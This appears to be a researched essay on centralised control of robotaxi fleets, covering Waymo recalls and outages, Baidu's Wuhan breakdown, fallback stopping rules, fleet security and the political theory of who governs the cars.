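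The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Citing the recall filing, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones days later.

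Sources differ on whether an entry by three cars came before or after that update. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates it to 5 November, before the update, while Rivers gives 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which makes the later date more likely. The update therefore probably did not prevent the next failure.

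California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways from 11 November. It said the cars had repeatedly entered roadworks despite the restrictions and corrections since May, and that one had tried to get past police who were slowing traffic. Waymo extended the pause nationwide. It had offered motorway trips in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

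On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed lanes, for which the only remedy so far was to keep the cars off motorways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed through software.

The restrictions worked each time because they kept the cars off motorways, and so out of closed motorway lanes. The judgement that the cars were ready to return was wrong. Each correction dealt with known incidents, but roadworks vary in their signs, cones and traffic, and the cars continued to misread some of them. Several cars also made the same mistake on the same day, which is to be expected when cars with identical software drive through the same roadworks.

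### Training without collecting the recordings

Unlike central training, which sends selected recordings to the company's data centre, federated learning leaves recordings in the cars. A server sends every car the current model, and each car trains it for a while on its own recordings. The cars send back only the changes to the weights, and the server averages them, usually giving more influence to cars with more examples. It then sends out the combined model for the next round.

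Suppose one car's training on 100 examples would raise a weight by 0.4, while another's training on 300 examples would leave it unchanged. The server raises the weight by 0.1, because the first car supplied a quarter of the examples. This averaging has a drawback for rare events. If only one car in a thousand has encountered a school bus, updates from the other 999 can dilute what it learned.

Zhang, Bosch and Olsson (2021), in *End-to-End Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, trained models to predict the steering angle from camera images. Federated learning matched the accuracy of central training and needed less communication. Steering suits federated learning because the driver's own movements provide the correct answers, so nobody has to label the images.

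*FedDrive* (Fantauzzo et al., 2022) studied a harder task, in which a model assigns every point in a street picture to a category such as road or pedestrian. Different cars see different cities and weather, and the results depended heavily on how the training accounted for these differences. The cars would also need labels for these pictures, which people usually add after the pictures are uploaded.

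Federated learning does not always reduce the amount of data a car sends. A model with 100 million weights at two bytes each takes up 200 megabytes. Over 100 rounds, a car that sent all of its changes would upload 20 gigabytes and download the same amount. The upload alone equals about 15 hours of the 3-megabit-per-second video stream that Neumeier allowed for remote driving. This is far less than a car would send if it uploaded everything it recorded, but it might be more than if it uploaded only a few selected minutes. Compressing the changes or training only part of the model reduces the amount sent.

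Keeping recordings in the car partly protects passers-by whose faces and movements were recorded, but someone who obtains one car's weight changes can sometimes reconstruct parts of the images used to compute them. Keeping the recordings there also makes faults harder to investigate. Waymo's engineers traced the school bus fault by analysing individual events, and an average of weight changes would not have shown them a car moving off to clear the way for a bus.

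Federated learning also does not make the fleet's driving less centralised. The company still chooses the model, combines the changes and decides when to install the result. Every car receives the same version, so a bad average would reach the whole fleet, as a bad central release would.

### How fast should a correction spread?

Waymo's cautious twelve-day rollout in November 2025 left some cars running faulty software while they waited for the correction. If cars received it at an even pace, the fleet drove about 1.7 million miles on the faulty version in that time. At one citation per 1.2 million miles, an immediate update could have prevented one or two violations. Austin alone counted five after 5 November, although its count may include some that led to no citation.

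An immediate update would also have put any new mistake into more than 3,000 cars at once. The August release was itself meant as an improvement, but its fault reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The last car was corrected eight weeks after the first known event. A human driver who misunderstands the school bus law is a danger on her own route, but the cars with this fault drove two million miles a week in several cities.

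A company can avoid part of this choice by temporarily restricting where its cars drive. Wrongly closing a road to the fleet usually means longer trips and lost fares, so the company can often apply a closure to every car within the hour. Faulty software or a mistaken reopening can endanger people, which is a reason to begin with a few cars. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo could have kept its cars off school bus routes during school hours while it tested the software correction. It would have lost some morning and afternoon fares, but a gradual rollout would then have exposed far fewer children to the old version.

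## What happens when the central side fails?

A single fault or event affecting a fleet's control centre, servers or mobile connection can stop many cars at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars waited at dark traffic lights because too few people were free to answer their requests. In Wuhan in March 2026, about a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in moving traffic, probably after losing contact with its servers. The central side can also fail while the connection is working, by sending a wrong command or update that makes the cars do the wrong thing.

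Average reliability figures don't show the risk of a whole fleet failing at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars is out of action 0.1% of the time. If the cars fail independently, an average of one is out at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are out together is about one in nine million. Now suppose the cars never fail by themselves but all depend on a server that is down 0.1% of the time. The average is the same, but all 1,000 cars are out together for almost nine hours a year.

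### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. The city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home, according to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo's ADS treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that crossing is safe and appropriate. The car waits until someone answers.

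The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for about five hours. The power cut also reached Waymo's premises, so at about 3 pm the company began calling some cars back to the depot. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to remote staff rose far above their usual volume. Answers took longer, and some cars added to the congestion by waiting for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and resumed them the next day, except where the power was still out.

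Waymo does not explain why the surge came so long after the first lights failed. The power cut may have spread during the afternoon. The sun also sets shortly before five in San Francisco in late December, and an unlit traffic light is harder to see in the dark.

The commission counts a "stoppage event" whenever a car stands still for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and had 1,593 of these events, almost two per car. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in at most 63 events, and some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

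Waymo points out that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights. But the 96% figure may understate the disruption, because it includes any car that blocked a junction for a quarter of an hour and then drove on. The commission had asked how long the stoppages lasted, and Waymo's answer gives no durations. By definition, the 1,593 events lasted at least 53 hours in total.

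Waymo knew of two cars that police or firefighters had to move themselves that evening. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, complained at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that her colleagues were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". She was describing a wider pattern, so Waymo's count for one evening does not contradict her. Even one such car takes a firefighter away from other work during an emergency.

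Of Waymo's two main remedies, the automatic alert should let the company suspend rides sooner. The other, marking an area as having a power cut, reduces requests to assistants however many cars are there, which hiring more assistants would not do. But staff have to mark the right streets, because if the area is too large, a car might treat a working light that it cannot see clearly as dead.

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules, because the cars had handled most dark traffic lights correctly and the company had already made improvements. That argument is reasonable for power cuts, but in an earthquake or a large fire, hundreds of cars would need help at once with problems other than dark traffic lights, and seventy remote staff can fall behind within minutes.

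### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 pm, Wuhan police received the first calls about Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis blocking the road, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Li and Woo reported for Reuters the next day that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Some stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). The police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis.

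One passenger, Lu Guanggu, described his trip to Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road, but the app still showed his trip as active. About half an hour later, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, and a trip of about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* adds that lorries were speeding past on both sides, and that the system repeatedly hung up when he called the number on the rear-seat screen.

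Another passenger got out more easily. His screen displayed a driving system fault and a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button, and an agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and let him get out. *Consumer Daily* retold his story in an article that FintecDaily republished as *Users Find Apollo Go Available in Parts of Wuhan* (2026).

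### What is known about the cause

Neither Baidu nor the authorities have published an official finding. The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary explanation and did not elaborate. On 2 April, an official at the Wuhan transport bureau promised that the results of an investigation would become public. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily. Huxiu's *Can Wuhan's Robotaxi Model Go Nationwide?* (2026), a late November account of Baidu's Wuhan business, mentions months of corrective work but does not identify the fault.

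The usual explanation in the Chinese press is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. Ifeng's *Apollo Go's Wuhan Breakdown, 100 Days On* (2026) presents this as fact but names no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, had reached a similar view within days of the event. He told Wang that when many cars stop at once, the cause is more likely to be a breakdown in communication with the central system than a failure of the driving software.

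The passengers' accounts mostly support him. Both heard that the network was to blame. If Lu remembers correctly, his car could still drive, since it moved out of the traffic after the SOS system responded. The other passenger's SOS call went through quickly. Unless the SOS button used a separate connection, this suggests that his car had mobile reception and that the fault was in Baidu's servers, not the phone network.

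However, a complete loss of the cloud should have affected every one of Baidu's hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan that was on the road. Cars that were not reported stopped may have been parked, or may have stopped where nobody complained. Or perhaps only some cars depended on the part that failed or had received a faulty setting. A wrong command from the servers could also stop cars simultaneously, and outsiders could hardly distinguish it from a lost connection. Nothing published points to an attack, but without a finding nobody outside the investigation can rule one out.

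No one has confirmed whether the connection failed, which part of it failed if so, or why the cars stopped in their lanes. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) notes that robotaxis generally pull over to a safe place when something goes wrong.

### The permit freeze

In April, Chinese authorities stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new tests or enter new cities. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, met officials from the cities concerned and told local governments to review their operations and improve safety monitoring. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story, as The Standard noted in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after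 Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services running.

The national review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, Bloomberg reported on 24 July in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Momenta received one of the first and announced on 21 July that it could start road tests in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026).

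Baidu's own service took longer to recover, and the fault in Wuhan also affected other cities. *After 60 Days Off the Road, Wuhan Calls for Apollo Go* (Wang Tiemei, 2026) reports that by late June the company was operating normally again in Shenzhen, Chongqing, Chengdu and Suzhou, but still offered no rides in Nanjing or Hefei. In Wuhan, passengers could book again from August in a few outlying districts, though some in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car. In November local officials told residents that Baidu was running road tests in one development zone to prepare for a phased return to paid service.

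The freeze kept fleets from growing while officials looked for similar weaknesses. But the authorities lifted it without publishing what had gone wrong in Wuhan. Engineers at other companies therefore cannot check whether their own cars share the fault, unless regulators have told them privately. Passengers cannot judge this either. In August, Baidu updated its risk notice, which now lists network failures, power failures and hacking among the known risks that riders accept by ordering a car.

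### Three failures that need different remedies

The San Francisco power cut and the Wuhan breakdown both left driverless cars standing in the road for police to deal with, but the causes were apparently different. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars still had a connection and were waiting for a remote assistant to become free. If the press accounts are right, Baidu's cars in Wuhan had no connection, so more assistants could not have reached them. News reports often treat the two as the same kind of breakdown. Gioino, for example, calls the San Francisco power cut probably the closest parallel to Wuhan.

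| Failure | What do the cars do? | How do they recover? | What would have helped? | What would not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few people (San Francisco) | Wait for answers, each for a different time | One by one, as staff catch up | Fewer questions, staff in reserve, earlier suspension of rides | A second mobile network |
| Lost connection (probably Wuhan) | React at about the same time, by a rule stored on board | When the connection returns, or when staff arrive | The ability to finish the trip or park without help | More remote staff |
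| Wrong command or update | Carry on driving by a wrong rule, or stop because of it | When a correction reaches them | Staged releases, a second person's approval, quick reversal | More remote staff or a better connection |

The school bus fault of August 2025 belongs in the bottom row. Waymo's servers and network were working, so the faulty release reached most of the fleet. Baidu's central data failed in August 2024, when a map fault led the company to suspend service in Wuhan, according to FintecDaily. Wrong data can be harder to notice than the other two failures because the cars may keep moving and the office still receives normal signals from them.

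One failure can also cause another. When a lost connection returns, a hundred stopped cars may request help in the same minute, more than the centre has staff to handle. A mistaken road closure could send dozens of cars into the same side street, where they block one another and need help.

Backups are useful only if they survive the event that disables the main system. A car that can use two mobile operators' networks still loses its connection if both operators' masts in the area lose power. In San Francisco, the power cut disabled traffic lights and also affected Waymo's premises when the company needed to bring cars in. In Wuhan, passengers found that the help line could fail along with the car. An emergency call that runs through the same servers as the driving service is likely to fail when most people need it.

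### Why stopping can be dangerous

A car that stops is less likely to hit anything, but it may block other traffic. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that designers who rely on a stop as the safe response assume the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. On a quiet street it usually can. But on a fast road, a driver who comes round a bend at 80 km/h needs about 72 metres to stop, assuming she takes one second to react and brakes firmly at 5 metres per second squared. If she first sees the stopped robotaxi at 50 metres, she has to swerve to avoid hitting it.

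Staying in the car and getting out are then both risky for the passenger. Waymo generally advises riders to stay seated with their seat belts fastened, though they may leave if they judge it better. Baidu's screens in Wuhan showed similar instructions. A seat belt gives some protection in a collision from behind. Anyone who gets out on an elevated road has to cross moving traffic to reach the edge, where there may be no pavement.

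Stationary cars can also harm people elsewhere. Tandon and colleagues collected incidents from news reports, public hearings, city records and a court case. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance on its way to a shooting in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. Emergency workers had to steer the car away by hand. In San Francisco's North Beach district in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets. The city's transport agency had also complained of repeated unplanned stops in front of buses and trams.

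Pulling over is a sensible rule, but it is not always enough, because a vehicle may stop in a poor place. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as part of their safety response, and some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

This collection shows that such harm happens, but not how often. It doesn't count the stops that prevented a crash, which rarely make the news. Tandon and colleagues also misread one important case. They blame a sudden stop for further harm to the pedestrian in the 2023 Cruise collision, but the car dragged her while pulling over. That case shows the danger of the opposite rule, that a car should always clear the lane.

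The right response depends on what has failed. A car whose cameras and lidar have stopped working should brake at once, because it can no longer detect what is ahead. A lost connection leaves the sensors, map, steering and brakes intact, so the ADS can drive on to a lay-by or the next exit. If the reports from Wuhan are correct, Baidu's cars responded to a lost connection as if their sensors had failed.

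A designer might still have had a reason for the rule. Without a connection, nobody in the office can help if the car gets stuck or a passenger falls ill, and where local rules require a remote safety officer to watch the car, continuing unwatched may break those rules. These are good reasons to end the trip soon, but not to stop in the fast lane. A Chinese national standard that reached its final draft in June would require the ADS to handle a lost connection by itself. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Zhang, 2026) reported in August that the government had presented its first binding rules in this field.

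Tandon and colleagues propose that cars should understand people better, for instance by following a police officer's gestures or spoken instructions, and that remote staff should guide cars out of trouble. Remote guidance could have cleared some junctions in San Francisco if enough staff had been free, but it cannot help a car without a connection. A car that could follow an officer's hand signals might have left the Third Ring Road without help from Baidu. Such a car would need more dependable software than Waymo had in November 2026, when the company recalled its fleet over hand signals.

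### If an intruder controls the centre

Someone who broke into a control centre could cause any of these failures on purpose. The damage would depend largely on how many cars a single account can reach. If a remote assistant's account can advise only the car that has just requested help, an intruder using it could mislead only that car. With an account that can change service areas or install software, the intruder could affect the whole fleet.

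The risk of an intruder taking over the whole fleet also rises with the number of accounts that can reach every car. Suppose each account has a 1% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, independently of the others. If 70 people hold accounts that can reach all 3,000 cars, the chance that an intruder gains control of the fleet that year is about 50%. If only two people hold such accounts, it is about 2%. If both accounts are needed for every fleet-wide order, it falls to one in 10,000. The 1% is invented, and real break-ins are seldom independent, because one deceptive message can fool several colleagues. But the example shows why a company should give most of its staff access to one car at a time, and only for as long as the request lasts.

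Digital signatures on updates offer little protection against an intruder who can use the company's own signing system. Limits stored in the car can help, such as rules against leaving the operational design domain or installing software while moving. The company's servers could also hold unusual orders to large numbers of cars until a second person confirms them.

The hardest command to protect is the emergency stop that halts every car. Staff need it to work immediately if they discover the fleet is driving dangerously, so a long confirmation procedure would defeat its purpose. But an intruder could use the same command to repeat what happened in Wuhan across several cities. The danger is smaller if the command makes each car find a safe place to park by itself, because a false alarm would then mainly cost the company fares and leave passengers looking for another taxi.

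## Is central control a technical necessity or a political choice?

Central control is partly a technical necessity and partly a political choice. A company that runs driverless cars has to pool its records of rare events, correct faults in every car and keep someone available to answer for a car with nobody in it. The political choices are who owns the recordings, who decides where the cars may go, who can stop them and who pays for the trouble they cause. In the United States, companies and state governments make most of those decisions, often against the wishes of the cities where the cars drive.

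### The case for central control

Engineers need records from many cars to find a fault like the school bus fault of 2025, which led to about one police citation for every 1.2 million miles. A robotaxi that drives 70,000 miles a year would take 17 years on average to receive one, which is probably longer than it would stay in service. Waymo's whole fleet, at two million miles a week, received one about every four days.

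She then has to correct it in all of them. An outdated robotaxi endangers people who never agreed to use it, whereas someone who puts off updating her phone mainly endangers her own data.

An empty car also needs someone to take responsibility for it. After a minor collision, a taxi driver can show the police her licence, give the other driver her insurance details and move the car out of the way. If the car is empty, someone elsewhere has to deal with the police and the other driver, and needs the authority to move the car and the money to pay for the damage.

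These are good reasons to centralise some of the work, but they don't show that one company should do all of it. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports from crews at every airline, and the Federal Aviation Administration can order all owners of an aircraft type to correct a fault, but the airlines arrange the work themselves. *Regulating Robotaxis* (Smith and Wansley, 2026) notes that aviation companies first competed on safety and later cooperated on it. It also sees a safety benefit in having several robotaxi companies, because if an intruder forces one to ground its fleet, another can pick up the stranded riders.

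The argument from rare events also has limits, because a company doesn't need millions of miles of pooled data to learn that its cars must recognise a fire engine. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the federal safety regulator NHTSA, wrote to robotaxi companies about cars that had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. According to Axios, he told them that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

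### What engineering leaves open

San Francisco is running a trial that lets Waymo's cars use an otherwise car-free stretch of Market Street. Waymo's engineers could make the cars able to drive there, but the city had to decide whether to allow it.

The cost of empty driving is another open question. Smith and Wansley report that Waymo's cars in San Francisco spend more than 40% of their driving time without a passenger. Waymo has a reason to reduce this, because empty trips earn nothing, but it does not pay for the delay they cause other people. Cities also spend money preparing for the cars. *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from NACTO, an association of city transport officials, says that cities usually pay for this from general funds and take staff away from other projects. A fee per trip would shift these costs to the companies and their riders without changing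 the driving software.

### Winner's distinction

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner asks whether some technologies bring a particular arrangement of power with them. He separates two claims that people often confuse. The stronger claim is that a technology requires the arrangement in practice, as a car requires wheels. The weaker claim is that the technology is strongly compatible with the arrangement but would also work with others.

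Winner's clearest case of a technology that requires a particular political arrangement is the atom bomb, which is too dangerous to exist without a strict chain of command. Solar power is his example of a technology that is only compatible with one. Its supporters say it suits local, democratic control because people can build it in small units, but they don't say it needs democracy.

Winner also distinguishes conditions inside an organisation from conditions in the society around it. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that railways, ships and cotton mills would need strict authority even after a revolution, because someone must coordinate the work. The historian Alfred Chandler later argued that safe, regular railway traffic required a hierarchy of managers. Winner accepts that large technical systems are highly compatible with central management, but leaves open whether they require it. He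 warns that people tend to dismiss appeals to liberty or justice with the reply "that's no way to run a railroad".

A robotaxi fleet seems to require some authority inside the company. Someone has to decide which software version the cars run, because two managers cannot install conflicting versions in the same car. But this doesn't mean the company must also decide which districts get a service or how long to keep pictures of people on the pavement. A company that defends those powers by citing the need for safe updates is using an internal requirement to justify power over outsiders.

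Scholars have since disputed Winner's best-known example. He repeats a biographer's account that the New York planner Robert Moses built some 200 bridges on Long Island too low for buses, to keep poor and Black people away from Jones Beach. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, replies that American parkways already barred buses and lorries almost everywhere, so Moses could hardly have allowed them on his. Other roads and a railway also served Long Island, and the story rests on two interviews. Joerges also reports the sociologist Steve Woolgar's objection that Winner treats one disputable account of a technology's effects as settled fact.

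If Joerges is right, a traffic rule kept the buses out, and the height of the bridges mattered little. A fleet's service area is also set by a rule. Raising 200 bridges would be very expensive, but a company can redraw a geofence in minutes if someone with the power to do so orders it.

Winner's better example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to 600, although nobody had planned this. Smith and Wansley expect a similar tendency towards concentration in robotaxis. Development costs are much the same for ten cars as for ten thousand, and a bigger fleet can offer shorter waits, which attract more riders.

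Winner adds that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before they have invested in it and grown used to it. Smith and Wansley make a similar point about the politics of regulation, noting that a few companies own all the robotaxis, whereas about 92% of American households have a motor vehicle and may resist new rules for it.

### Zittrain's tethered devices

In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "tethered appliances" for devices that their makers can change remotely after sale but their owners cannot easily alter.

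Zittrain's main example is a dispute over television recorders. A Texas jury found that the satellite company EchoStar had infringed patents held by its competitor TiVo. In August 2006, the court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable recording in all but 192,708 of the infringing units already in customers' homes. EchoStar could do this with one update, whereas nobody would have sent officers to millions of homes to seize the recorders. The order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain wrote.

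Zittrain identifies three ways to control people through such devices. A maker can build in limits beforehand, a court or regulator can order a change to devices already in use, and the device can send information about its user. Robotaxis allow all three. The cars stay inside a service area, California removed Waymo's cars from its motorways with a single order in November 2026, and the cameras record riders and passers-by. Zittrain reports that the FBI had already made at least one carmaker secretly turn the microphone in a car's built-in assistance system into a listening device.

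He gives two reasons to worry about enforcing even good laws. If an official misreads a law, perfect enforcement applies the mistake everywhere. And a system that independent courts supervise in one country works just as well for a government that has no such courts.

Zittrain's critics mostly dispute his preference for open devices. A writer at the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, accuses him of posing a false choice, because tethered and open devices can exist side by side. According to another article there, the journalist Virginia Postrel agrees that the iPad is a sealed box but thinks the alarm about this is overblown. *Zittrain's Future of the Internet Reviewed* (Internet Governance Project, 2008) credits Zittrain himself with documenting how the openness that made the internet inventive also let in spam and viruses.

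The critics have the better case on openness for driverless cars, since hardly anyone would want strangers to rewrite a taxi's braking software. Robotaxi riders also don't own the car, so they lose no property when the company changes it. But Zittrain's point about power applies more strongly to robotaxis than to television recorders, because whoever can give orders to the company can decide where thousands of people may travel.

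### Six functions, one by one

The table applies Winner's test to six functions of a robotaxi company. The alternatives are technically plausible, but few companies or cities have tried them at scale.

| Function | What has to be central? | What could be arranged differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | A tested version and a way to send it to every car | An outside body could approve releases or order corrections |
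| Routing | Shared information about closures and traffic | Each car could choose its own route, with tolls to discourage crowding |
| Service areas | The technical limits of the automated driving system (ADS) | A city or state could decide where cars drive within those limits |
| Stopping | A way to halt cars that share a dangerous fault | Police could stop a single car on the spot, and a fleet-wide stop could need two approvals |
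| Data storage | Selected recordings of faults and collisions | The car could delete the rest, or an independent body could hold the recordings |
| Remote help | Someone who answers and has authority to act | A local or independent centre could do the work for several companies |

Software updates come closest to a technical requirement for central control, but the company that writes the software need not own the cars. A city could buy vehicles and software from a supplier, as it buys trains, and decide for itself where and when they run. Smith and Wansley consider public ownership and also regulating robotaxi companies like water utilities. They think either could reassure riders about fares and coverage, but with less competition and innovation.

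Where a fleet operates depends on both technical limits and political decisions. Whether a car can drive safely in snow is a technical matter that a city council can't change. But when a car can serve two districts equally well, the choice between them is political and depends on fares, fairness and local wishes.

Data storage is probably where companies keep the most power without a technical need. Engineers need recordings of a car's mistakes and investigators need recordings of collisions, but neither group needs a searchable archive of everyone who walked past. Deleting recordings too early can lose useful evidence, though, because engineers may not realise for weeks that an ordinary-looking scene was the first sign of a fault.

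A remote-help centre shared by several companies could spread its staff over more cars. But its assistants would have to learn each company's systems, and a citywide power cut would overload it with requests from every fleet at once.

### Two roads and a toll

Drivers who each choose the fastest road can slow one another down, which is why routing looks like a natural task for central command. A standard example, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, shows why the slowdown happens and how to prevent it without giving anyone orders.

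Two roads connect the same two places. The first is long but wide, and always takes one hour. The second is short but narrow, and takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of all cars that use it. The narrow road takes half an hour if half the cars use it and an hour if all of them do.

A driver who thinks only of her own time picks the narrow road, because it never takes longer than the wide one. Every other driver does the same, so *x* = 1 and the average journey takes one hour.

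If a planner could assign the cars, a share *x* would spend *x* hours on the narrow road and the remaining 1 − *x* would spend one hour on the wide road. The average would be

*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 = *x*² − *x* + 1.

The average travel time is smallest at *x* = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers save 30 minutes, and the other half take as long as before.

A toll can produce the same division. Suppose the authority charges drivers on the narrow road an amount they value as much as half an hour. With half the cars on it, the narrow road takes 30 minutes and the toll is worth another 30, which equals the hour on the free, wide road, so nobody gains by switching. If more cars used the narrow road, it would be worse than the wide one and some drivers would leave it, and if fewer did, others would join.

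The drivers are no better off at first, because those who save half an hour pay a toll equal to the value of that time. The gain goes to the authority as toll revenue, which is worth an average of a quarter of an hour per car. Whether drivers benefit depends on how the authority spends the money, which is another political choice.

A company can use central routing to reach the optimum only if it controls every car. With two companies of equal size, each minimising its own cars' total travel time, two-thirds of the cars would use the narrow road and the average journey would take 7/9 of an hour. If a company controls just a tenth of the traffic, it can reduce the average only to 0.91 hours, by sending all its cars the long way round, and its own passengers get none of the benefit. A toll on every car can bring the average down to 3/4 of an hour, however many companies there are.

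A public authority still has to set the toll, and it needs to know roughly how much traffic slows as volume grows. Drivers also value their time differently, and a charge that a lawyer ignores may force a cleaner onto the slow road. When a street is full of firefighters, the authorities should close it rather than charge a toll.

Smith and Wansley favour congestion charges, tolls on busy roads and market prices for parking. They report that after New York began charging drivers to enter lower Manhattan in January 2025, travel times on the bridges and tunnels into it fell, though it was too early to know the lasting effect. San Francisco taxes ride-hailing and robotaxi trips at up to 3.25% of the fare, or 1.5% in an electric car, but has no such tax on private cars. Private drivers would fill much of the space that taxed cars left on Pigou's narrow road.

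### Los Angeles, June 2025

Protesters in downtown Los Angeles set at least five Waymo cars on fire on 8 June 2025, during demonstrations against immigration raids. Waymo then removed its cars from the area with guidance from the city's police, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests* (2025). 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025) reports that Waymo disabled the cars' ability to drive into downtown but kept serving the rest of the city.

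The restrictions then spread beyond the streets where cars had burned. On Monday Waymo limited rides in parts of San Francisco where it expected protests, but declined to say which parts or for how long, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Due to protests, Waymo limits San Francisco service* (2025). For the nationwide "No Kings" protests on Saturday 14 June, it paused its Los Angeles service in an area including Santa Monica, Inglewood and Glendale. KFI AM 640's *After Cars Torched, Waymo Robotaxis Suspended During "No Kings" Protests* (2025) reported that the pause would extend to San Francisco, Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix. Waymo confirmed a suspension but gave no details, so its full extent in those cities is unclear.

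Waymo had good reasons to leave downtown. The police had warned that burning batteries release toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride. A spokesman said that no riders or staff were harmed and that passengers had got out before the attacks (Mathews, 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*). Many human taxi drivers would also have stayed away from those streets.

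These reasons are weaker for a pause across most of a metropolitan area. Human drivers would each have weighed the risk, and some would have kept working in Santa Monica. When one company makes the decision, all its cars stop running at once, and people who only wanted to get to work lose their rides. The legal journal Jotwell's review of Smith and Wansley's article suggests that many households will keep a private car for emergencies such as floods, even if robotaxis are reliable. Smith and Wansley would require companies to maintain enough cars for emergencies.

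The civil liberties objection is that withdrawing transport makes it harder for people to exercise their right to attend a lawful demonstration. None of these reports suggests that officials asked Waymo for the wider pause. But a government that wanted fewer people at a protest would now have to persuade only one company instead of stopping thousands of drivers. If Waymo had published the boundary, reason and expected end of each restriction, outsiders could at least have judged whether it was proportionate.

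Waymo did not believe that protesters had targeted its cars on purpose, but Gioino reports that activists gave a motive, claiming that Waymo shared the cars' camera recordings with the Los Angeles police.

### Police requests for recordings

The activists' concern had some basis. In April 2025, 404 Media reported that Los Angeles police had obtained a Waymo recording while searching for a driver who had hit a pedestrian and fled. Police access is easiest to justify in cases like this, because the victim has a strong interest in the recording and investigators routinely ask shops for similar footage.

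Waymo told 404 Media that it releases data only after a valid legal request, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order. It narrows overly broad requests and sometimes refuses to provide any data. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has since repeated this policy, most recently in EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* of November 2026. Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* calls her stance "pretty remarkable", partly because each car has 29 external cameras. The policy can frustrate the police, or at least fail to help them. In June 2026, Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* reported that a thief had escaped in a Waymo and that the police got nothing from it.

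Smith and Wansley are less reassured by such promises. They describe the companies' statements as carefully hedged and say that nobody has independently verified them except through some public records requests. Robotaxi companies also have a motive to please the police, because officers can decide how strictly to treat a car that breaks a traffic rule. Smith and Wansley argue that a city would probably debate a councillor's proposal for police cameras on every street, but that robotaxis could cause the same loss of privacy without a debate. Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* adds that legal scholars consider it unsettled how the constitutional limits on searches apply to robotaxi recordings.

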